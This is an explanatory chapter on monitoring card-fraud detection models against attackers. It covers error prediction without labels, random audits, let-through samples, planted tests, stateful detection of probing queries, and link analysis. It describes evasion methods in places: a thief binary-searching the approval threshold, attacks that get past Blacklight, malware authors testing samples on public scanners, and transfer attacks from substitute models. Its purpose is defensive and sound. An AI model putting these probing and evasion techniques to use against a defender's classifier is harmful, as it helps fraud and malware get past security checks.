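A few true outcomes can improve the comparison. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combined the scores of several models on 1,000 unlabelled cases with 20 labelled ones, and its error estimates were better on average than those of eight other methods. Card fraud is much rarer than the outcomes in most such tests, so an issuer would need far more labels. A random sample of 20 approved payments would contain no fraud 98% of the time.

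### Predicting the model's errors

A model that works well overall may fail repeatedly on certain cases, such as small payments at new online shops. A second model can learn from past errors to recognise such cases. The card issuer then counts how many of today's decisions resemble those errors.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) found that the error predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Their method, developed at J.P. Morgan, uses the predictor only to separate likely large errors from the rest. It raises an alarm when the share of likely large errors has clearly increased, using limits that remain valid however often someone checks. The researchers trained models to predict incomes in individual US states and applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its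 alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected only 1% of the harmful changes.

The method controls false alarms on the assumption that harmless cases resembling errors don't become more common. An attacker could break that assumption by making many odd but legitimate payments, and staff might start to ignore the monitor after enough false alarms. The method also isn't guaranteed to detect a new kind of error. For example, fraud that resembles cases the model judged correctly in the past doesn't raise the share of likely errors.

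The best-known version for card fraud is PRODEM, by Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard. They tested it on nine months of data from a large issuer, with more than 3 million payments a month. They trained an ordinary fraud model on the first two months and the error predictor on the third, then used the remaining six to see whether PRODEM detected the fraud model getting worse.

The error predictor is a larger and slower neural network than the fraud model, which has to decide while the customer waits. For each payment, it learns to reproduce the fraud model's score and estimate the chance that the resulting decision is wrong. The researchers call this reverse distillation, because in ordinary distillation a small model learns to imitate a large one. PRODEM then counts the likely errors among blocked and approved payments. It raises an alarm if the estimated share of fraud value caught falls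 below 75% of its starting level, or if estimated false positives rise above 125% of their starting level. A third limit applies to the ratio of false positives to frauds caught.

On payments, 66% of the decisions PRODEM marked as errors were wrong (precision 0.66), and it found 64% of all the wrong decisions (recall 0.64). The best alternative, which treated uncertain scores as likely errors, had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.48. PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month, and the other methods raised theirs in the fifth or sixth. One of those methods was a KS test at the 1% level, which should react to tiny changes in data of this size. Its late alarm is surprising and makes the comparison harder to interpret.

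A second dataset, with about 5 million card accounts a month, gave similar precision and recall and another alarm in month four. The estimates followed the direction of each change, but not always its size:

| Change from the first to the sixth test month | Actual | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments: share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Payments: false positives | +201% | +170% |
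| Accounts: share of fraud value caught | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |

On one dataset, PRODEM underestimated the fall in the value of fraud caught, and on the other it overestimated it, so an issuer couldn't correct the figure by a fixed amount. The published formula for this measure also divides by the true value of all fraud, which nobody knows before the labels arrive. An issuer would have to estimate that total, and missed frauds are the hardest part of it to estimate.

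Label delay also affects the error predictor's training. The predictor learned from the third month's outcomes and began monitoring in the fourth. If labels take up to six months to arrive, an issuer wouldn't have all the outcomes for month three until month nine, when the test ended. In live use, the issuer would have to train the predictor on older errors or incomplete labels, and the results might be worse.

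For the invented issuer, a warning one month earlier is worth $200,000 per deception. But the issuer could detect the doubling from early complaints about two weeks after it began, much sooner than from a monthly estimate. Solozobov also considers PRODEM's monthly figures too coarse for daily or weekly decisions. PRODEM would be more useful where customers complain late or rarely.

Both datasets are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Sethi and colleagues also studied models that deteriorated in normal use rather than models that were deliberately deceived. An error predictor with a recall of 0.64 would find 4,480 of the invented issuer's 7,000 errors in an ordinary month, but 4,400 of those could be wrong blocks and only 80 missed frauds. Overall recall therefore doesn't measure how well the predictor finds missed frauds, the errors that matter most in a deception.

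Now suppose the attackers get another 1,000 frauds approved by copying payments that the model has always judged correctly. The predictor has no past errors of this kind to learn from and may mark none of them. In that case, it would still find 4,480 errors and its estimate wouldn't change, but its true recall would drop from 64% to 56%. Only true outcomes, for example from a random audit of approved payments, would reveal the drop.

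The result could be different if the attackers reused an old weakness. If the fraud model had often missed stolen cards at online electronics shops, the predictor could have learned that pattern, and a new wave of such fraud would raise its count of likely errors. The issuer could then run the slower model overnight on each day's approved payments and send the most suspicious ones to investigators, who might stop some of the goods before they leave the shop.

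## Getting true outcomes sooner: random audits, let-through samples and planted tests

Investigators who check the most suspicious approved payments will stop some fraud, but they will rarely look at the payments that seem safest, and a successful deception makes fraud look safe. To learn how often the model is wrong, the issuer has to check decisions it has no particular reason to doubt.

An issuer can get true outcomes sooner in three ways. In a random audit, it investigates a random sample of approved payments to measure how often the model misses attacks. In a let-through sample, it allows a small random share of the payments the model would block, to measure how often the model is wrong to block them. In a planted test, it sends a known attack through its own system to check that the model still catches it.

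### Random audits of approved payments

Investigators can audit a card payment simply by phoning the cardholder. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe investigators who already do this for alerts. In a random audit, they make the same call about a payment chosen at random, regardless of its score.

The issuer needs a lot of these calls because missed fraud is rare. In an ordinary month about 0.10% of approved payments are fraudulent, and in the deceived month about 0.20%. Suppose the issuer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. The approximate number of audits is:

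*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the old and new miss rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for 5% and 80%. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives about 8,000 audited payments. This is slightly too low because the expected counts are so small, and an exact calculation gives about 9,000. In a sample of that size, the issuer would expect 9 frauds in an ordinary month and 18 in a month when the model is deceived. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more frauds, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting the deception.

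Smaller changes need far more audits, while the same relative change in a common problem needs very few:

| Old miss rate | New miss rate | Audits needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.20% | 8,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 29,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.12% | 165,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 70 |

False reports from honest customers can easily outnumber true ones. If one customer in 200 fails to recognise a genuine purchase, 9,000 calls will produce about 45 false reports of fraud and only 9 true ones. Investigators therefore have to follow up every denial, for example by asking the shop for the delivery address. The opposite mistake, recording a fraud as genuine, is harder to correct. A customer tricked into sending money to a criminal will truthfully say that the payment was theirs, and a thief who has taken over an account may answer a question sent through the app.

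At an assumed $5 each, 9,000 audits a month cost $45,000, or $540,000 a year. That is hard to justify for the invented issuer, because faster detection was worth at most $350,000 a year to it and counting early complaints reveals the doubling in two weeks at almost no cost.

Random audits are more useful when complaints understate a rise in fraud. If attackers choose customers who rarely check their accounts, the issuer's estimate from first-week complaints rises by only 17%, but a random audit still finds about 18 frauds where it used to find 9. Audits also find frauds that nobody would have reported. An issuer could run one full audit a year to measure the share of fraud that goes unreported, and another whenever a chart of blocked payments raises an alarm. With a false alarm about every 200 days and a deception every two years, the audits prompted by alarms would cost about $100,000 a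 year. Those audits would not help with a deception that leaves the chart flat.

The issuer can also reduce the number of calls by asking each customer about all of that month's payments. If the average card is used for ten payments a month, 900 calls cover 9,000 payments. But a thief often uses the same card several times, so the frauds come in clusters and the total varies more by chance. If missed frauds typically come in threes, the issuer needs about three times as many calls, or 2,700, still far fewer than 9,000.

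Random audits work for other security models too, provided someone can establish the truth. An email provider could have its analysts check a random sample of delivered attachments. A tax office that relies on face recognition could write to a random sample of the people it has apparently recognised and ask whether they registered a company. If the office checks 300 people this way and finds no impostor, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its accepted identities are false, because at a higher rate, at least 95% of samples that size would include an impostor.

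### Choosing payments by risk

Auditing only high-scoring approvals can detect a rise in fraud among them with far fewer audits, but it misses frauds that attackers have disguised well enough to get low scores. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of approved payments contain 300 of the issuer's 1,000 missed frauds, a rate of about 3%. About 260 audits would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But the attackers in the running example gave their 1,000 additional frauds very low scores, so the rate among high-scoring approvals stays at about 3%. The issuer would find nothing unusual even if it audited all of them.

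A compromise is to audit risky payments more often while giving every approved payment some chance of selection. The issuer then weights each result by 1 divided by its chance of selection, as Dhama does for missing labels. If the issuer audits one in ten payments in a group, each fraud it finds there counts as ten.

Suppose 400 of the 40,000 approved payments from new accounts are fraudulent, as are 600 of the other 950,000 approved payments. The table compares three ways of dividing 9,000 audits between the two groups.

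| Audits of new accounts | Audits of other accounts | Frauds found, on average | Weighted estimate of all missed frauds | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 364 (simple random sample) | 8,636 | 9 | 1,000 | 332 |
| 1,300 | 7,700 | 18 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 43 | 1,000 | 344 |

Without weights, the issuer would estimate from the 43 frauds in the last row that it misses about 4,700 frauds a month. The weights correct this, but the estimate is then no more precise than one from a simple random sample. Each fraud found in an older account counts as 190, so finding one more or one fewer changes the total considerably. Moderate oversampling reduces the chance error by about a tenth. An attacker who knew the issuer concentrated on new accounts could also use older ones, where audits would be less likely to find the fraud.

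Which approved payments the issuer should audit most often depends on what it wants to learn. To estimate money lost, it can make a $2,000 payment ten times as likely to be audited as a $200 one. To check a suspect data source, it can use its decision records to find the approvals that relied on that source and audit more of them. In every case, the system should select payments after approval and record each payment's chance of selection, because the issuer needs those chances to weight the results and can't reliably reconstruct them from memory.

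### The evidence from tax audits

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has used random audits alongside a selection model for decades. Its National Research Program has audited about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Ordinary enforcement audits concentrate on returns likely to need correction. The IRS trains the main scoring model for those audits only on results from the random audits.

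*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, used the random programme's results from 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which they knew every outcome. Each year, a simulated tax office chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using up to 500 entries from each. It learned the results a year later, so it had to choose the first two years' audits at random. The researchers then compared the simulated office's estimate of the average underpayment with the true figure.

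| How the office chose its audits | Tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Typical variation between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, with higher chances for riskier returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
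| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% and reduced the tax found by about 5%. In the first two rows, the office used its model to estimate results for the returns it hadn't audited. In the third, it weighted each audited return according to its chance of selection, which removes bias in theory but lets a few heavily weighted returns shift the total.

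An issuer that only wanted the smallest typical error might therefore prefer the mixture with 10% random audits, despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues argue that estimates without a guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public policies. Such a guarantee also matters in fraud detection. The simulation replayed old returns, so nobody could adapt to the new selection method, but attackers who knew how a model filled in the missing outcomes could choose frauds that it would count as legitimate. The bias could then be much larger than 6%.

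Random audits also burden honest people. More than half of the random audits in the simulation found less than $200 to correct, and the researchers cite evidence that such audits can affect later compliance. For the card issuer, about 999 of every 1,000 calls would go to a customer with nothing to report. A short message in the app would bother customers less, and the issuer could then phone only those who don't reply.

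An organisation that investigates only the cases its model selects can wrongly conclude that the model catches most bad cases, because most of the cases it selects are bad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, found that the main measure of one IRS selection system was its no-change rate, the share of audits that led to no correction. GAO reports that a pilot of a newer model measured revenue instead. A low no-change rate shows that the system seldom selects accurate returns, but it doesn't measure how many inaccurate returns the system misses.

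The IRS may soon have fewer outcomes of either kind. FedScoop reports that the random programme's sample fell to about 1,500 returns in 2020, then rose to 4,000 in 2021. Officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expect staff cuts to reduce the number of audits, and warn that the agency may not have enough results to train new models or retrain old ones after a change in tax law. A card issuer that cut its investigation team because its model seemed to work well would face the same problem.

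### Letting some blocked payments through

Complaints and audits of approved payments can't show how many of the issuer's 10,000 monthly blocks are wrong, because a blocked payment has no outcome. Suppose the issuer approves a random 1% of the payments it would have blocked, and about 40 of these 100 turn out to be fraudulent, costing it $8,000. It can then estimate the model's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, at 40%. Chance typically shifts this estimate by about 5 percentage points, or √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100). Halving that error would take 400 payments and cost $32,000 a month.

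The issuer still has to label the released payments, and the last complaints can take 120 days to arrive. Instead of waiting, it can phone the 100 customers a day or two after releasing the payments, at a cost of about $500.

A let-through sample is nearly useless against the deception in the running example. Precision falls to 33% in the deceived month, but that change could easily be chance in a sample of 90, and precision falls to the same level in the month with less fraud. The sample is better at revealing an attack that makes the model block honest customers, such as one that uses false complaints to corrupt its training data. If wrong blocks doubled to 12,000 while the model still caught 4,000 frauds, precision would drop to 25%. The issuer would release 160 payments that month, so the drop would be about two and a half times the typical chance error.

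The most detailed public account of the practice comes from Stripe, which processes online payments for shops. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains the method with a model that scores payments from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 50. In the example, 100,000 of 1,000,000 payments score above 50, and Stripe lets a random 5% of those 100,000 through. Of the 5,000 payments let through, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each represents 20 payments, so about 80,000 of the payments scoring above 50 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and get through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

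That last step assumes that someone reports every approved fraud. If a third went unreported, the model would have missed 15,000 frauds and caught only 84%. A let-through sample therefore can't replace random audits of approved payments, even for calculating the share of fraud caught.

Stripe refined the method by releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Manapat suggests thinking of this as a monthly budget for fraud let through on purpose, such as $10,000, which a company should spend where it learns the most. The system records each payment's chance of release and later weights the outcome in the same way as a risk-based audit.

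Suppose half of the invented issuer's blocked payments score just above the threshold, and 20% of these are frauds, compared with 60% of the other half. Releasing 2% of the lower-scoring half and 0.4% of the higher-scoring half would cost $6,400 a month instead of $8,000, but the typical error in the precision estimate would grow from 4.9 to 5.8 points. The saving is modest, and a stronger reason to favour payments near the threshold is that their outcomes help the issuer decide whether to move it. Manapat shows how to use the same weighted payments to compare any number of higher thresholds or new models without a separate live trial for each.

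Estimates become unstable when some payments have a very low chance of release. When Stripe first plotted its estimates over a moving 90-day window, they jumped up and down. The company might release only one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100 and count that payment as 10,000, so the estimate moved sharply whenever one entered or left the window. For the invented issuer, one such payment would count as much as a whole month's blocks.

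Let-through samples can also prevent a false suspicion of attack. In Manapat's account, a fraud model retrained after a year in use performed much worse than the original, although it used the same features and algorithm. Manapat attributes the drop mainly to the original model, which had blocked much of the fraud and so kept it out of the new training data, though many people first guess that the criminals have adapted. Released payments restore some of the missing fraud examples, and weighting them makes up for the rest.

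Wrong blocks deserve attention because, even when they are rare, they can make up half or more of all blocked payments. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and says the company's model wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, one million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrong blocks, so at most about half of the blocked payments could be fraudulent, even if the model caught every fraud. The article doesn't explain how Stripe measures wrong blocks, so readers can't tell how accurate the 0.1% figure is.

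### The objection to admitting fraud

In a let-through sample, the issuer knowingly approves payments it believes to be fraudulent. The 40 additional frauds raise the monthly number of missed frauds by 4%, and each one may harm a customer or shop. The issuer should at least bear the loss. In the kind of fraud that Manapat describes, the bank takes the money back after the shop has sent the goods, so if a company let such a payment through as an experiment, the shop would lose money unless the company compensated it.

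The issuer can often avoid the problem by phoning a random sample of customers whose payments it has blocked. Making 100 calls costs $500 and lets no fraud through. This is the better first choice for most card payments, but it works less well if many customers don't answer or if a thief has changed the phone number on the account. In those cases, the issuer may only be able to find out whether a payment was fraudulent by releasing it and seeing what happens later.

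If the issuer randomly releases some payments it would otherwise block, it has to prevent thieves from exploiting this by retrying. A thief who tries the same card 100 times, with a separate 1% chance of release each time, has a 63% chance of at least one approval. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole checkout session, mainly because repeated attempts aren't independent and would distort the statistics. For security, the issuer should go further and make one decision per card for the whole month, using a secret key so that outsiders can't predict it. The issuer can also cap the size of the payments it releases, but then it learns nothing about wrong blocks above the cap.

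In other fields, a single release could do damage with no fixed limit. A card fraud costs about $200, but one malicious program on an engineer's computer helped thieves take more than $6 billion from Binance in October 2026. An email provider can release a suspicious attachment into a sandbox instead of a real inbox, although some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. A bank that doubts a new customer's identity shouldn't open an account to see what happens, because if the customer is an impostor, the person whose identity was stolen could suffer for years. Instead, the bank can invite a random sample of rejected applicants to a branch, where an employee examines their documents. Impostors will mostly stay away, and so will some honest people, so the result gives only a minimum number of wrong rejections.

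An organisation that never lets anything through and has no substitute check has only its model's predictions to rely on. This happens in Dhama's method when an issuer declines every payment of some kind. Reports of attempted fraud from cardholders or the police may supply a few labels, but not a random sample.

### Planting known attacks

A planted test needs no investigation, because the defender already knows the right answer. The issuer can set up its own test cards and arrange with a few shops to send payments that imitate earlier frauds. If the model approves a test payment, another program cancels it before the shop releases any goods.

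Suppose the model normally catches 80% of such tests. With 200 tests a month, chance typically moves the monthly catch rate by 2.8 percentage points, or √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200). A fall to 60% would be seven times that, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The issuer could notice such a fall before the month ended. After six days and 40 tests, it would expect to have caught 32, and catching only 24 would already be more than three standard deviations too low.

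Planted tests require far fewer cases than random audits because every test is an attack. The issuer would probably find no fraud in 200 random audits.

But the catch rate for tests falls only if the model or the data reaching it has changed. Poisoning, a broken device database or an altered threshold could cause that. In pure evasion, the attackers change their payments and leave the model as it was. If the issuer's tests copy last year's frauds, the model will still catch 80% of them while it misses 1,000 more real frauds a month. A good test result means the model still catches old attacks, but it doesn't show whether the model catches attacks the issuer hasn't thought of.

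The tests also have to differ from one another. An unchanged model gives the same score whenever it receives the same features, so sending one payment 200 times counts as only one test. Each test should pass through the whole system, because one that sends features straight to the model would miss a corrupted feed.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted tests on security officers for many years. A system called threat image projection occasionally adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. An officer who sees a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

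The tests also keep officers alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that people are more likely to overlook threats when threats are rare, and that officers almost never get feedback from real ones. A card-fraud model doesn't become inattentive, but the clerks who review its decisions might, so the issuer could also add known frauds to their queue.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 officers at a European airport had examined over four years. The target was to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. They first examined how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than chance. About 100 tests per officer gave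 a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8.

The number required can be predicted with the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Here *k* is the factor by which the number of tests increases. In the first six months, 93 tests gave a reliability of 0.7. Increasing the number to 159 (*k* = 1.71) raises the reliability to 0.8. An issuer could use the same approach to work out how many tests it needs to compare the clerks in its review team.

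By the last six months, officers needed 189 tests to reach 0.7, because most of them were detecting nearly all the planted threats and their scores had become hard to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The two machine types used about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least 10% a year. An average officer saw 345 tests every six months, enough to see many images more than once over four years. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

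The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. These provide a rare check on whether planted tests measure anything useful. Across 1,184 covert tests, officers found 79% of the items. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But officers detected planted images at a higher rate than real items, so an officer who finds 90% of planted threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones.

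One reason is that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 such images, with and without the threat, to 83 officers. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, and officers were more likely to notice these threats. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%.

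Easy tests distorted the results much more. When the researchers left out images of uncluttered luggage, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. A card issuer that builds its tests from frauds it has already caught will likewise overestimate its model, because those are the frauds the model detects most easily. The tests should also include frauds that customers reported after the model had approved them.

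A model could learn to recognise tests more thoroughly than an airport officer does. If the issuer labels its test payments "fraud" and later trains the model on them, the model may learn that a particular range of card numbers or a cooperating shop means fraud. It would then catch almost every test without being any better at stopping thieves. The issuer should keep a separate list of test payments, outside the model's data, and use it to remove them before training. It should also change the cards, shops and amounts regularly, and occasionally have employees make covert purchases through ordinary shops and phones. If the model does much better on the planted tests than on the covert purchases, the tests are probably too easy or too familiar.

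The table gives the monthly cost of each method for the invented issuer, assuming $5 for a call and $10 to prepare a planted test.

| Method | What it measures | Monthly cost | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 9,000 approved payments | Missed attacks | $45,000 | Days for one payment, about a month for the full sample | Small increases, and frauds that the customer mistakes for genuine payments |
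| Let-through sample of 100 blocked payments | Wrong blocks | $8,000 in fraud and $500 in calls | Days by phone, up to 120 days through complaints | Missed attacks, and any kind of payment that the issuer never releases |
| 200 planted tests | Whether the model still catches known attacks | $2,000 | Seconds for one test, about a week to confirm a large fall | New attacks, and tests that the model has learned to recognise |

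## Noticing trial attempts and links between cases

Before attackers use their best stolen cards, they often try a few payments to learn what the issuer's model approves. Each trial, and each fraud that follows, can look like an ordinary purchase. But attackers tend to reuse the same amounts, phone or address. The issuer can notice this by comparing payments, while a model that scores each payment separately can easily miss it.

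### Traces of testing

The table lists four signs that someone may be testing the model, with invented figures as examples. Each sign can have an innocent cause, so it justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

| Trace | One item on its own | The group | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical attempts | A declined payment of $320 | One phone tries six amounts at the same shop within ten minutes | A customer looks for the limit on a new card |
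| Small payments on many cards | A $1 donation | 200 cards give $1 to one charity within an hour | A televised appeal |
| Scores just below the threshold | A payment that scores 0.79 | 1,800 payments a month score between 0.78 and 0.80, where 1,600 is usual | A change in one of the features |
| New accounts that only test | A new customer's first small purchase | 30 new accounts each make three small purchases and then stop | A special offer for new customers |

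A thief rarely sees the model's score but does learn whether a payment went through, which is enough to find the largest purchase that will be approved. Suppose a thief at an electronics shop starts with a range of $0 to $640 and always tries the middle of the remaining range: $320 (declined), $160 (approved), $240 (approved), $280 (declined), $260 (approved) and $270 (declined). After six attempts, the thief knows the limit is between $260 and $270. In the issuer's records, the scores of these attempts approach the threshold of 0.80 from both sides.

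*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a check for this pattern in image classifiers, which flags accounts that often submit images for which the model's two most likely answers have almost the same probability. The issuer could similarly look for cards or phones with many scores close to the 0.80 threshold. It should include declined payments, because a thief who has found the threshold can stay well below it afterwards. The 1,000 additional frauds in the running example had very low scores, so those frauds wouldn't cluster near the threshold.

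Small payments on many cards usually come from a thief who has bought a list of stolen card numbers and wants to know which ones still work. If a charity normally receives five $1 donations an hour from one bank's customers, 20 or more would arrive by chance in only about one hour in three million. But if the thief tests 200 cards from 40 banks, each bank may see only five of the payments, while the company that processes the charity's payments sees all 200.

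### Remembering past attempts

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for an attacker's series of trial attempts instead of judging each item alone. The paper studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by repeatedly changing an image slightly and checking the model's output. Its system stores a compact version of each account's recent images and measures the average distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours among them. If that distance is too small, the system flags the image and the operator can close the account. The researchers set the limit so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

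Closing accounts doesn't help much against an attacker who has many of them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each image with everyone's recent images. To make this fast, their system reduces each image to a fingerprint:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, and calculate a hash of each window together with a secret number. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,053 hashes.
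3. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with the stored ones, and flag the image if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match any one of them.

Each hash covers only a window of the image, so changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, and most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. A single hash of the whole image would change completely with the slightest alteration. Fingerprints for a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, and the operator can delete them every day or two.

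Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image tasks against five kinds of attack, one of which starts with the same halving search that the thief at the electronics shop used. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It needed an average of 2 to 7 images for four of the five kinds, and 19 to 48 for the fifth. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it also refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts, though some would rarely have succeeded by then anyway. Chen and colleagues' earlier system flagged less than 2% of the attackers' queries in the same kind of test, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded at least 78% of the time.

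An attacker who knows that the operator deletes the fingerprints every day can pause after each refusal and continue the next day, but the fastest attack would then take about three years on average. Larger changes to the image worked better for the attacker. When the researchers allowed changes four times as large as usual, Blacklight detected only 40% of two kinds of attack. Lowering the limit from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised detection to 95% for one kind but didn't help with the other, and false alarms rose to 0.74%. Researchers have since found attacks that get past Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

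*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that any system of this kind must trade missed tests against false alarms. In a simplified version of its model, each query is a single number, and the detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm when a result repeats. If the attacker's changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, the detector can catch at most about 95% of them without false alarms. With a standard deviation of 1, it can catch at most 38%, because most of the changed numbers round to a different whole number. Coarser rounding would catch more of them but would also confuse more honest queries with one another.

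Card issuers face a serious problem in detecting trial attempts by their similarity. In the attacks on image models, the altered image must still look like the original, so the attacker has to send similar images. A card thief has no such constraint and can test with payments as different as $5 at a bakery and $60 at a petrol station. Honest payments are also much more alike than random photographs. Thousands of customers buy the same monthly train ticket, just as a security camera produces thousands of nearly identical pictures.

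The issuer can still use the method if it sets the limits from each shop's own history. For example, it could round the amount to the nearest $10, combine it with the shop and the phone model, and store a hash of the result. It would then count how many different cards produce the same hash within 24 hours. If one combination normally appears on five cards a day, an attacker who adds 30 tests in one day raises the count to 35. Spreading those tests over a month raises the monthly count from 150 to 180, an increase of only about two and a half times the typical chance variation. Counting over a longer period is therefore of limited help, because it also picks up more innocent matches.

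Detecting an attacker's trial attempts could let the issuer act before it loses any money. Early complaints reveal that missed frauds have doubled after about two weeks, so a warning before the first fraud would save roughly $93,000. With one deception every two years, the saving averages about $3,900 a month, enough to pay for 780 phone calls at $5 each. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 calls a month, so the issuer would do better to investigate groups of matching attempts than to call about every flagged payment.

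### Tests the defender can't see

Some attackers test their methods without contacting the target. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that malware authors often submit early versions of a program to public scanners such as VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. They read the results and change the program until no product flags it. The company they attack may see only the final version, which arrives once and resembles nothing in its records.

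An attacker can also build a substitute model and test attacks on it. Because models tend to share mistakes, a file or image that fools the substitute may fool the defender's model too. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect this, since the first query the defender receives may be the finished attack. A card thief would find it harder to build a good substitute without a bank's payment data, but could test attempts on another bank that uses the same supplier's model.

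Security companies can see some of the tests on public scanners. Saul and colleagues obtained VirusTotal reports on the sandbox behavior of about 91,000 files. A malware author can avoid leaving such traces by testing files on a private computer with a few antivirus products installed.

A defender who missed the attacker's trial attempts can still look at what a file does after it arrives. Malware authors can disguise a program's code fairly easily, but changing its behaviour without making it harmless is harder. In tests by Saul and colleagues, the F1 score of a detector that examined only the files themselves fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year, while a system that also used behaviour stayed at 0.975. The files were ordinary malware from 2019 and 2020, so the result doesn't show how well the system would cope with malware authors who tested their programs against it.

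### What a shared phone adds

Attackers who leave no trace of testing may still reuse a phone or an address when they commit the fraud. Link analysis looks for such shared details among accounts or payments, including those the model has approved.

Suppose an issuer has 50 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If the accounts are unrelated, an average of 0.5 would be fraudulent, and there is a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that none are, so few managers would investigate.

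Now suppose that all 50 accounts use the same phone. To judge whether this suggests fraud, the issuer has to know how often honest and fraudulent accounts share a phone with that many others. In the table, 1% of the issuer's 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, and half of the fraudulent accounts are on phones shared by 50 accounts.

| | Sharing is rare among honest customers | Sharing is common among honest customers |
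|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts on such phones | 500 | 500 |
| Honest accounts on such phones | 50 | 5,000 |
| Chance that an account on such a phone is fraudulent | 91% | 9% |
| Expected fraudulent accounts among the 50 | 45 | 4.5 |

In the first case, the shared phone raises the expected number of fraudulent accounts from 0.5 to 45, although no account's own score has changed. The 45 is an average over two possibilities. The phone probably belongs either to a gang, and nearly all the accounts are fraudulent, or to something like a hostel, and nearly all are honest. Calling five of the customers would usually show which is true.

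Such calls can be cheap. Suppose the 1,000 additional frauds in the running example all came from 20 phones, with 50 stolen cards used on each. Five calls per phone would cost $500, plus $25 for each harmless device that staff had to rule out. The same $500 would pay for 100 random audit calls, with an 82% chance of finding no fraud. But if the attackers used a separate phone for every card, a search for shared phones would find none of these frauds.

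A good detail to compare is one that attackers find expensive to change and honest people seldom share:

| Shared detail | What the attacker needs to avoid the link | Why honest people might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Another phone, or software that imitates one | Families, libraries, hostels |
| Address | Another place to receive post | Apartment blocks, student housing |
| Bank account | Another account, perhaps in a helper's name | Couples, parents and children |
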